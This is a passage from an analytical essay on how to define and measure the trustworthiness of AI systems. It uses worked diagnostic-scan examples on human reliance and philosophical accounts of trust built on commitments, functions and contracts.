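| Wrong first answers corrected | 24 of 30 (0.8) | 27 of 30 (0.9) |
| Right first answers kept | 4 of 10 (0.4) | 9 of 10 (0.9) |
| Final answers right | 78 | 86 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 88% |
| Switch fraction | 75% | 70% |

The model's success probability is 0.8 in both columns, but the hasty doctors do worse than the model alone and the careful doctors do better. Agreement and switching are only slightly higher for the hasty doctors. A supplier that reported a 90% agreement rate as a sign of success would be citing the group that performed worse.

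*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines complementarity as the claim that a person supported by an AI can outperform either alone. In this example, it requires doctors to correct wrong advice in more cases than they reject right advice. The careful doctors correct wrong advice in nine cases and reject right advice in three, while the hasty doctors do so in four and six cases respectively.

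The two shares need to be read together. Someone who accepts contrary advice at random, say 70% of the time, will correct 70% of her wrong first answers and keep 30% of her right ones. Her two shares add up to 1 however often she accepts the advice. The hasty doctors' shares add up to 1.2, compared with 1.8 for the careful doctors, which means the hasty doctors can barely tell right advice from wrong.

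### Three views of what counts as appropriate

Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies. They call them the traditional view (ten studies), the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues (ten) and the dominance view (two). The table shows how each view classifies four of the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
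|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The traditional view does not take the first answer into account. It defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Every case with a right final answer then counts as appropriate reliance, so the overall score is just the accuracy of the final answers. Errors that the AI did not cause also count as over-reliance. The careful doctors are wrong on 11 of the 20 scans where the advice was wrong, an over-reliance rate of 55%, but on ten of those they had made the same mistake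 before they saw the advice.

The appropriateness view avoids this by counting only disagreements. Researchers use the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and co-authors proposed in 2023, mostly in high-stakes fields. It measures whether the AI's influence on people helped or harmed, so even a useful correction can count as "over-reliance".

These differences make published rates hard to compare. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis list a formula for over-reliance that divides the number of right first answers people abandoned by the number of all initial disagreements. The hasty doctors' rate is 6/40, or 15%, by this formula and 16/20, or 80%, under the traditional view.

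The appropriateness view seems the best of the three for testing whether people can tell good advice from bad, but it requires them to answer before they see the AI's advice. In ordinary use, many people ask the AI before forming an opinion. Answering first may make people more critical, in which case the experiments would overstate how well people resist bad advice outside them.

### An ideal user of the same information

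All three definitions of appropriate reliance depend on hindsight. If a doctor follows advice that has a 95% chance of being right and it turns out to be wrong, her choice can count as a failure under each definition, even though it was sensible.

Ziyang Guo and three co-authors proposed an alternative in 2024, based on statistical decision theory. They compare people with an ideal user who has the same information, knows the value of each outcome and updates beliefs correctly. In the example, a doctor who knew only that she and the model disagreed should always follow the model, because it is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. She would then be right on 80 scans, compared with 78 for the hasty doctors.

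A user with more information should be held to a higher standard. Suppose the software shows a warning on seven of the 40 disputed scans, and that the model is right on one of those and the doctors on six. On the other 33, the model is right on 29 and the doctors on four. The ideal user follows the model unless there is a warning, and is right on 50 + 6 + 29 = 85 scans. She still accepts wrong advice four times, but no one with only this information could expect to do better. The careful doctors were right on 86, which suggests that they know something more, perhaps from the patients' histories.

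The method also separates two causes of the hasty doctors' seven-point shortfall. They accept the model's answer in 30 of the 40 disagreements, compared with 33 for the ideal user. A user who accepted only 30, but chose them as well as possible, would expect about 82.7 right answers. Accepting too little advice therefore accounts for about 2.3 points of the shortfall, and accepting it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 4.7. Urging these doctors to trust the model more would address only the smaller cause.

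Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that this framework works only when the options, outcomes and goals are already settled. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right about which path was shorter, but the hiker needed to know how to stay safe in the storm. Waiting or turning back might have been better, but neither was among the options.

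They add that advice can change what a person wants, and therefore the standard for judging the advice. But they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful because the reasoning behind it was sound. Their objection applies equally to success probability. It is a good reason to limit these measures to tasks with a settled standard, but a weaker reason to stop using them to assess how scans are read.

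Personal advice often has no such standard. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. Each participant saw replies from three AI advisors built from that person's answers to a questionnaire about their values. One advisor matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons.

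When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants picked the advisor that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the one that matched on everything. The share who would use none of the three advisors rose from 12% for advice to 38% for acting on their behalf. Because the dilemmas have no answer key, the study can't show how many wrong answers good advice corrected, or whether people were right to prefer the advisors they chose.

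### What trust questionnaires predict

Questionnaires take less work than recording every decision, and nearly all the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review include some self-report. Raees and Papangelis argue that ratings of trust or confidence do not measure whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, whether or not it is right. The review bases this claim on earlier studies and does not test it.

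In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI system and their intention to believe it. These ratings correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed the system's advice, and accounted for about 18% of the variation between participants. Questionnaires therefore give some information about reliance, but how often people follow advice does not show whether they follow it when it is right. Participants who used the underlying evidence more gave the system lower ratings, as might be expected if they were checking its advice.

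Questionnaire scores may sometimes predict the opposite of how people behave. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire to measure complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but they say the idea needs more research.

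A better questionnaire would not be enough. Even one that predicted agreement perfectly would hardly distinguish the hasty and careful doctors, whose agreement rates are 90% and 88%.

### Human-AI teams in experiments

In October 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to beat the people alone when they were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used much weaker systems than today's.

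The second pattern is likely to persist as AI improves, because a more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes for people to catch. Suppose a new version of the diagnostic model is right on 95 scans, including all but two of the 60 that the doctors get right alone. The model can now correct 37 of the doctors' errors, and the doctors are right where the model is wrong on only two scans. If the careful doctors still correct 90% of the errors and keep 90% of the right answers, they can expect 58 + 33.3 + 1.8 ≈ 93 right answers, two fewer than the model alone. They judge advice as well as before, but overruling the model now loses 3.7 right answers on average and saves only 1.8.

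Later experiments have tried to improve how people judge advice, often by adding explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received either one combined recommendation or advice broken down by type of data, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined recommendations and 3.8 points for advice broken down by type of data.

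The explanations did not clearly help people recognise errors, however. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow advice somewhat more often, whether it was right or wrong, which raises the total number of right answers whenever the AI is usually right. In the scan example, doctors who accept contrary advice ten percentage points more often, regardless of the case, gain three right answers and lose one.

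*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples made people better at accepting right advice than explanations that listed only the features behind the AI's answer, with an estimated improvement in relative AI reliance of between 0.3% and 32.9%. But people who saw examples were between 1.0% and 24.6% worse at keeping their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. The ranges are wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic, and proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low.

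Raees and Papangelis also found mixed results for other methods. Second opinions and designs that force people to think before accepting advice improved reliance, but displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect. The last result matters for the idea that accurate confidence levels make a system trustworthy, because those levels help only if people use them.

The experiments may also be a poor guide to professional work. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, many of them online workers paid to judge things like hotel reviews or pictures of birds, and seven used a simulated AI. People put more effort into checking when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, so a rate from such a task may not hold in a hospital. Most studies also lasted a single session and used tasks with one right answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and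 colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which does not fit a choice between accepting and rejecting it.

### A formula for the match

Some researchers build the user's perception into the definition of trustworthiness itself. Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, propose

T = 1 / (1 + |Tᵢ − Tₚ|).

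Tᵢ is intrinsic trustworthiness, the share of the qualities needed for a task that the system has. Tₚ is perceived trustworthiness, which depends on how the behaviour people observe compares with the behaviour they expect:

Tₚ = (B/φ) · exp(−γ|B − φ|).

B is the observed behaviour, φ is the expected behaviour, and γ sets how sharply a mismatch between the two lowers the result. For example, if a robot moves awkwardly, an observer may doubt that it will manage to pour water into a glass, even if it has all the sensors and motors it needs. Expectations also depend on how transparent the system seems, whether people or the machine itself appear to have determined how it works, whether a human oversees it, and the observer's personality.

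The overall formula gives strange results at the extremes.

| System | Tᵢ | Tₚ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, and seen as excellent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Useless, and seen as useless | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Excellent, but seen as useless | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Useless, but seen as excellent | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A robot that has none of the necessary qualities and shows none of the expected behaviour gets a perfect score. Improving a system can also lower its score. If a developer raises Tᵢ from 0.6 to 0.9 but users do not notice, Tₚ stays at 0.6 and T falls from 1 to about 0.77. A dangerous robot that everyone admires also scores at least as high as a good one that everyone avoids.

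The formula therefore measures how well a system's reputation matches the system, which is close to what Lee and See call calibration. A buyer needs to know Tᵢ as well as this match. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted list of the qualities Tᵢ should include, and that the formula covers only one observer at one moment. They present the formula as a basis for future experiments.

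### Whether users belong in the definition

Measures of appropriate reliance have a similar weakness, because they measure what users do, whereas trustworthiness is supposed to be a property of the system. If a model is wrong every time it disagrees with the doctors, and they ignore it every time, their relative self-reliance is a perfect 1. A hospital can also raise its scores by hiring better doctors, without changing the model.

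Defenders can reply that any system that gives advice in practice has users, and that its design affects how well they use it. Suppose two models are each right on the same 80 scans. When the first is wrong, it highlights an area outside the lungs, so the doctors notice and keep nine of their ten right answers. The second model's mistakes look plausible, and the same doctors keep only four. If they correct 27 of their own errors with either model, they get 86 scans right with the first and 81 with the second. The doctors and the success probability are the same in both cases, so the difference of five is due to the model.

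This reply is convincing for comparisons with the same users. When the users differ, as with the hasty and careful doctors, the result doesn't show which model is better. Success probability can also account for users if the test covers the doctor and the model together. Such a test has to specify who the doctors are, what they see on the screen and how much time they have.

Users also change, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the skill to do it themselves. Suppose that after some years the careful doctors, on their own, get only five of the ten cases right that they used to get right and the model got wrong. If they still keep 90% of their right answers, and nothing else changes, their expected total falls from 86 to 81.5. Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures stay at 0.9, because they cover only how doctors respond to advice, not how many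 right answers the doctors start with.

Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people should want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, to be efficient and to result from what the system can objectively do. He imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses a model to diagnose COVID-19 from X-rays. Bob accepts the model's right answers and rejects its wrong ones, but only after studying the documentation, asking colleagues for second opinions and having an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues rely on the model just as appropriately with much less effort.

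Ferrario concludes that they trust the model more than Bob does. He treats trust as a quantity that describes reliance, rather than as a separate attitude. Trust rises when people monitor the system less and when they are more confident that it will succeed. A trustworthy system is one whose capabilities, such as accuracy, safety and robustness, give people good reasons to rely on it without much checking. Unlike the formula of Bisconti and colleagues, this definition does not count a useless system as trustworthy just because everyone knows it is useless.

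It also identifies a benefit that success rates don't measure, which is the time people save by checking less. With one model, doctors might have to check all 100 scans, at four minutes each, to get 86 right. If another model's warnings let them get 86 right by checking only 25, it saves them five hours. Researchers could test a new feature by recording whether people check less over time while still catching the errors. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has systematically tested the underlying model of trust, and that even well-founded reliance will sometimes lead to mistakes because AI predictions are only probable.

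Ferrario's account of trust is harder to accept than his account of trustworthiness, because it counts low monitoring towards a high level of trust. If a radiologist is too busy to check a model's reports, that counts towards her trust in the model even if she doubts the reports. A hospital that recorded only how little its staff checked could therefore mistake overwork for confidence in the model.

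## Trustworthiness as meeting obligations

Ferrario treats trust as a quantity that describes how people rely on a system. Most philosophers think trust is more than reliance, so a trustworthy person needs something more than a good record. They disagree about whether that is goodwill, a commitment or an obligation, and about whether software can have it.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, argued that people can rely on someone's habits, fears or self-interest, but that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits.

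Trust and reliance often occur together, but people can rely on someone without trusting him. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper to protect his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want them to be safe.

But goodwill is not enough. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if he means well, because the parents entrusted him only with the children. The engineers Bosch and colleagues interviewed similarly said that software should do nothing beyond its job.

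The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued that the difference between trust and reliance lies in commitments. In one of her examples, a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. Kelp and Simion (2025), in *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators*, use it to separate two kinds of expectation. His co-workers can expect sandwiches in the predictive sense, because he has brought them so often, but not in the normative sense, because he has no duty to feed anyone. If he has brought sandwiches on 98 of the last 100 days, the probability that he will bring them tomorrow is high, but nobody is entitled to feel betrayed if he doesn't. If he had promised to bring lunch for a meeting, his co-workers would be entitled to expect it even if his record were poor.

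The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains that her account also covers distrust. On this account, we trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to keep it, and we distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but do not rely on them. A doctor who never undertook to prescribe opioids therefore does not deserve distrust for suggesting another treatment. Similarly, a hospital that does not use its chest model to look for broken wrists does not distrust the model, since nobody offered it for that purpose.

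Hawley's *How to be trustworthy* (2019) defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A trustworthy person takes on only what she can do, and then does it. Her motives do not matter, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes. This makes Hawley's account easier than Baier's to apply to a company, and perhaps to a machine.

### Reliable AI instead of trustworthy AI

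The European Commission's expert group wants people to be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that the first part of this makes no sense. He compares three accounts of trust:

- On the rational account, trust is a prediction that someone will do something, whatever their motive.
- On the affective account, it also requires the trusted party to act out of goodwill towards the person who trusts.
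- On the normative account, it requires the trusted party to act on a commitment, and to be open to blame for failing.

All three accounts require confidence, a belief in the other party's competence, and vulnerability to what the other party does. A self-driving car can satisfy these conditions, because passengers can believe it drives well and can die if it doesn't. But Ryan argues that the rational account describes only reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist boss behaves properly towards the women who work for him only to avoid legal trouble. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but he is not trustworthy.

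AI fails the other two accounts, according to Ryan. Developers can program a system to display concern, but nothing matters to it, so the fact that someone is counting on it cannot motivate it. Nor can anyone hold it responsible. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility on the grounds that the car made its own decision. Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy encourages this kind of excuse. He recommends speaking of "reliable AI" and reserving trust for the people and organisations that develop and use it.

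He also rejects the compromise view that people can trust a network that includes both humans and machines, because an algorithm does not become trustworthy by being part of a trustworthy company. Users of the auction site eBay, for example, may trust the company to deal with fraud, but they merely rely on its algorithms to show them related products.

Ryan's conclusion changes little about testing. A hospital that calls its diagnostic model reliable instead of trustworthy will still want to know how often it is right, and for which patients. Ryan's concern about responsibility is more practical, but changing the vocabulary isn't enough to address it, and isn't necessary either, since people who call a make of car trustworthy still sue the manufacturer when the brakes fail.

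### Commitments and bad design

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, consider how Hawley's account might apply to software. An AI's design could play the role of a commitment, although the AI does not literally commit to anything. On this reading, a cancer model is "committed" to doing what its designers intended, and it is trustworthy if it does that.

Judging a model by its design is a problem when the design is bad. Suppose 100 patients have tumours, 70 of a common kind and 30 of rare kinds. One model's design covers only the rare kinds. It finds 29 of the 30 rare tumours and none of the common ones, so it fulfils its design in 97% of the cases that the design covers but misses 71 of the 100 tumours. A second model, whose design covers every tumour, finds 90 of them. Judged by their designs, the first model is more trustworthy. Simion and Kelp add a worse case,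 in which the designers deliberately make the model crash whenever a patient has a common tumour, so that each crash fulfils the design.

Hawley responds to a similar problem about people by arguing that taking on a role brings further commitments. Someone who becomes a doctor has to take on certain duties to patients, whether or not she mentions them. Similarly, a cancer model might have some commitments just because it is a cancer model. Simion and Kelp object that if commitments come from designs, the model's role commitments would have to come from a design for cancer models in general, and no such design exists.

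They also criticise the idea that avoiding commitments makes a system trustworthy. A self-driving car that refuses every request breaks no commitments, but it is less trustworthy than one that accepts requests and sometimes fails. The strict standard of Bastounis and colleagues has the same flaw, since it counts a model that always outputs "I don't know" as trustworthy.

### Obligations that come from a function

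Simion and Kelp base an AI's obligations on its function instead. The heart has the function of pumping blood, so there is a way in which hearts ought to work, and a heart that doesn't work that way is malfunctioning. Nobody has to suppose that hearts have goodwill or make promises. An artefact can have two kinds of function:

- Its design function is what its designer intended it to do. An invention can have one even if it never works.
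- Its etiological function is what earlier artefacts of its type did that benefited people and so helps explain why the type still exists. Knives have the etiological function of cutting, because people keep making them for that reason.

If the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Cancer models continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so a cancer model ought to recognise common tumours even if its designers left them out. This correctly ranks the model in the example that finds 90 out of 100 tumours above the one that finds 29.

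On this definition, an AI is maximally trustworthy for a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet the obligations that its function gives it for that task. The closer it comes to that maximum, the more trustworthy it is for the task. The statement that an AI is trustworthy, with no task specified, is true if the AI comes close enough to the maximum on every relevant task. The context of the conversation determines which tasks are relevant and how close is close enough. For example, patients who call a doctor trustworthy may have different tasks in mind from the people who run her hospital.

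This comes close to a success probability. The 2025 reply explains that an AI should be disposed to function normally, and to achieve the required effect when it does so in normal conditions. Neither text gives a formula, but for software whose behaviour is partly random, a natural one is

T = P(functions normally) × P(meets its obligation | functions normally),

with both probabilities measured in normal conditions. If a diagnostic model runs without a fault on 98% of scans, and gives the answer its function requires on 95% of those, T = 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93. That is the average of p(*x*, *c*) over normal inputs and contexts, with "desired output" defined as one that the function requires.

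The account therefore mainly adds a standard for which outputs count. The definition of success probability does not specify what counts as "desired", so a supplier could choose a standard that its product meets. Simion and Kelp take the standard from the history of that type of product, which no single supplier controls. Their account also gives reasons to include a quality in the lists that standards bodies publish, or to leave it out. A credit-scoring system ought to be explainable, because people whose mortgage application fails need to know how to improve their score. A cancer model need not be explainable to patients, in their view, because most patients could not understand the explanation.

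A second difference is that the threshold applies to each relevant task separately. Suppose the relevant tasks are finding disease, flagging unreadable scans and keeping records private, and the threshold is 0.9. A model that scores 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80 averages 0.92 but is not trustworthy in that context, because its score on the third task is below the threshold.

But a system's function can be hard to identify. The model for rare tumours is untrustworthy if its type is "cancer model", but may be excellent if its type is "specialist model for rare tumours". The account gives no rule for choosing between them, and a supplier would prefer the second. A completely new type of system has no history, so its only function is the one its designers intended, and the problem of bad design arises again.

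### Goodwill, duties and networks

Four philosophers responded to Simion and Kelp in a symposium in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, argues that trustworthiness requires goodwill, so an AI by itself can only be reliable. People can still trust a network of software, designers, companies and institutions, as long as the software is reliable and the people and organisations are trustworthy. She also objects that if AI could be trustworthy, it could also betray people, which seems wrong.

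Kelp and Simion give two replies to the objection that AI cannot be trusted because it cannot betray anyone. If betrayal means breaking a normative expectation, as the sandwich example suggests, an AI can betray people, because its function creates norms that it can break. If an AI cannot betray anyone, trust cannot require the possibility of betrayal, because people ordinarily say that they trust a well-maintained car and distrust their neighbour's old wreck. They add that Americans say they trust in God, although many of them believe that God could not betray them.

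The sandwich example shows that betrayal requires a broken norm, but a norm can be broken without betrayal. A lift that stops between floors has broken a norm for lifts, and the passengers are entitled to complain, but few people would say that the lift betrayed them. The second answer, which appeals to ordinary speech, is stronger, although Song or Ryan could reply that people use the word "trust" loosely.

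Kelp and Simion's objection to the network proposal is convincing. An institution can treat some groups unjustly even if all its staff mean well and all its machines work. Such an institution would still meet Song's conditions for trustworthiness. She could fix this by adding a condition about how the network as a whole treats people, but then goodwill and reliability would no longer be sufficient.

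Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI* (2023), raises two other problems, the first of which concerns doing more than duty requires. Suppose one device has an obligation to navigate and another does not, but both are equally disposed to do it. Choi thinks the second is at least as trustworthy, but on an account based only on obligations, its disposition to navigate doesn't count toward its trustworthiness. Kelp and Simion reply by comparing two nurseries whose records are identical, except that one gives each child a sticker at the end of the week. They argue that parents may prefer that nursery, but it is no more trustworthy. If a nursery seems more trustworthy because it serves more fruit, they say, that is because nurseries have a moral duty to feed children well, even where the law doesn't require it.

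This reply works for stickers, but the extra service that distinguishes Choi's devices is navigation itself. A driver who wants to reach her destination has no reason to prefer the device with the obligation, because what matters for her purposes is the success probability, whatever the source of the standard.

Choi's second problem is that having a function does not seem to create a duty. If a bioengineer created a woman whose mind was set on navigating vehicles, and she survived because she was good at it, she would still have no obligation to spend her life navigating. It is therefore unclear why software should have one. Kelp and Simion reply that functions impose only a conditional requirement. A satnav that nobody ever installs breaks no obligation, because a satnav ought to guide drivers only when it is working normally in normal conditions.

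That explains what the obligation is but not why it exists, and the reply does not discuss the woman. *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (Carter, 2023), another symposium paper, offers a better defence, which is that saying a diagnostic model should recognise tumours is no stranger than saying a heart should pump blood. But if "should" has only the sense that applies to hearts, an untrustworthy AI is a malfunctioning one. The claim that trustworthiness is more than reliability then amounts to the claim that someone has to specify what counts as working properly, which engineers who measure reliability already accept.

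### The recommender that works too well

Carter's own objection concerns YouTube's video recommender. Its function is to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue, and research has linked this function to its tendency to recommend conspiracy theories. If any function can create the relevant obligations, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it is as good as possible at keeping people watching, which Carter considers unacceptable.

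If Simion and Kelp restricted the account to functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces, AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes useful programs, would count as untrustworthy along with the recommender, because neither has such a function. Carter sees no way for the account to count AlphaCode as trustworthy but not the recommender.

Kelp and Simion accept that any function can count, and they defend the result. They hold that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly kills when his boss orders it. His conduct is abhorrent, but he is still trustworthy as a gang member. In their view, moral norms govern whether and how people should use the recommender, and its tendency to promote conspiracy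 theories is a reason to modify or avoid it, but those norms do not affect how trustworthy it is.

A small example shows what this separation leaves out. The table gives the results of 100 recommendations by two versions of a recommender.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the viewer watching | 90 | 95 |
| Of those, promoted a conspiracy theory | 15 | 30 |
| Success rate if watching is enough | 0.90 | 0.95 |
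| Success rate if conspiracy theories count as failures | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The new version is more trustworthy judged by its function, but less trustworthy judged by the standard of a viewer who wants accurate videos. Kelp and Simion's reply succeeds if they always name the task, because they can then describe both facts. It fails as a defence of the phrase "a trustworthy recommender", because a viewer who hears that phrase will reasonably take it as advice to trust the system. Calling the gang member "trustworthy" has the same problem, because his boss is right to trust him but his victims are not.

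The fourth participant, Rune Nyrup, raised the same objection. According to Kelp and Simion's summary, he instead derives the obligations from the norms that should govern the social practices in which an AI plays a human-like role. They reply that this may not help, since the recommender's social role could simply be to recommend things people will watch. If Nyrup adds that a practice must benefit everyone, the use of the recommender may not count as a social practice. And if taking over a human role brings moral obligations, machines that replaced factory workers would have them too, which Kelp and Simion find implausible.

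The last point is less damaging than it sounds, because saying that a factory robot ought not to crush people is a natural way to describe a requirement on its design and doesn't imply that the robot is a moral agent. Nyrup's proposal still needs an independent way to decide which norms should govern a practice, which raises the question of who decides when users, operators and other affected people disagree.

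### Contracts and warranted trust

Computer scientists have adapted Hawley's idea into a form that is easier to test. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call a model trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. The contract can concern accuracy, privacy, fairness or anything else that people find useful, and it includes the context of use. Each of the European expert group's requirements could be the basis for a contract. Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses trust in AI should state the contract explicitly, so that users don't assume one that the developer never meant to uphold.

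They illustrate the point with a model whose accuracy is no better than chance. Suppose it judges loan applications and is right for 90% of applicants in one group and 10% in another group of the same size. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so it breaks any reasonable contract about applicants in general. But once an explanation has revealed this pattern, a loan officer can hold the model to a contract that covers only the first group.

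An agent that has an 80% chance of solving each task is "capable" of solving all of them, but nobody would want to rely on it to do so. A usable contract for such a system therefore has to include a number, such as a success rate of at least 95% on a certain kind of scan. A system is then trustworthy to a contract if its success probability is at least the stated minimum for a stated kind of output in a stated context.

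Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish warranted trust, which is caused by the model's trustworthiness, from unwarranted trust, which is caused by something else. They imagine a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user may often be right. But the trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse.

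This leads to an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, change how trustworthy the model is, and measure people's trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Suppose two groups of doctors both expect a model to be right on 95% of scans, and it is. Zahedi and colleagues compare the user's estimate with the actual probability, so by their standard both groups trust the model appropriately. Now suppose researchers replace it with a model that is right on 70% of scans. A month later, the first group expects 75% and the second still expects 95%, because the first had been paying attention to the answers while the second had been judging by the interface. Measuring trust only before the replacement would have missed this difference.

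The experiment has to give people a fair chance to notice the change, so researchers who make the model worse would also have to publish new test results. Many doctors have good reason to trust a model because of its published results, and Jacovi and colleagues count trust in a sound evaluation as warranted. If the researchers leave the old results in place, these doctors will not react, and the experiment will wrongly classify their trust as unwarranted. The researchers would also have to use archived scans, since it would be unethical to worsen a model that doctors are using to treat patients. But Jacovi and colleagues point out that trust requires risk, and doctors who know that no patient depends on their answers have little at stake.

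### Measuring whether a system meets its obligations

The accounts differ considerably in how easily someone could turn them into a measurement.

| Account | What someone could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Baier: goodwill | How a supplier behaves when treating users well costs it money | Good conduct may have other motives |
| Ryan: reliable AI, trustworthy organisations | The system's success rate, and separately the organisation's conduct | The two results have no common scale |
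| Hawley: commitments | How many commitments a supplier breaks | A supplier can promise very little |
| Simion and Kelp: functions | Success rate on each task that the function requires | People may disagree about the function |
| Jacovi and colleagues: contracts | Success rate under the contract, and how trust responds to changes in the model | Some promises are hard to express as a test |

According to the University of St Andrews, Hawley's work contributed to an index that lets insurance companies measure their trustworthiness. The results of such a measure can depend on whether it uses the share of commitments kept or the number broken. Suppose one supplier breaks ten of its 200 commitments and another breaks one of its five. The first ranks higher by share, since it has kept 95% of its commitments and the second only 80%, but it ranks lower by number because it has broken ten times as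 many.

For the software itself, the accounts of Hawley, Simion and Kelp, and Jacovi and colleagues all reduce to a success rate, with the standard for success taken from a commitment, a function or a contract. They go beyond success probability when the obligations belong to the supplier. Suppose that two diagnostic models each miss the disease in five patients out of 100, and that both suppliers have promised to warn hospitals within a week of discovering a fault. If one does so and the other hides its faults, the models have the same success probability but only the first supplier meets its obligations. An auditor could measure this as the share of known faults that each supplier reported on time, but would need access to the suppliers' internal records, because hidden faults would otherwise be missing from the count.

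## Whether a good track record justifies believing a single answer

Even if a supplier keeps all its promises and its model is right 95% of the time, a doctor may still wonder whether she should believe the model's answer about a particular patient. Some philosophers think trustworthiness depends on whether she is entitled to believe that answer, and that a high success rate may not be enough to entitle her.

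In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) uses a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays to illustrate the problem, an example based on a 2021 study by DeGrave and co-authors. The training images of patients with Covid came from one collection and those of patients without it from another. The collections also differed in how much space there was above the patients' shoulders, and the model learned to use that difference. The model did extremely well in tests, but Vandenburgh argues that a hospital should not rely on it, even if it also works reasonably well in practice.

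### From reliability to knowledge

Vandenburgh takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief. His argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. People should believe something only if they know it.
2. A source is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to believe its outputs appropriately.
3. Therefore, an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are true.
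4. A belief can be true, and come from a reliable source, without being knowledge.
5. Therefore, a reliable algorithm can be untrustworthy.

The usual support for premise 4 is an example from Bertrand Russell. Someone glances at a clock that reads 8:14, and it is 8:14, but the clock has stopped. She has good evidence and a true belief, but she is right only by luck, so she does not know the time.

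The method in that example is sound and the luck lies in the surroundings, whereas the Covid model's luck is part of its method. Vandenburgh therefore also compares the model to the Blue Bus case, a standard puzzle about legal evidence. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming the company would be right more often than not, but most people think a court should neither stop investigating nor punish the company on this evidence alone. Vandenburgh adopts a common explanation, which is that ending the investigation and punishing the company both require knowledge that its bus caused the crash.

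He gives two reasons to think that some models are similar. If a disease is rare, a model that hardly ever reports it will have a high success rate, even if its outputs have nothing to do with who is ill. Developers also usually train models to be accurate, regardless of which features they use.

### Market shares and witnesses

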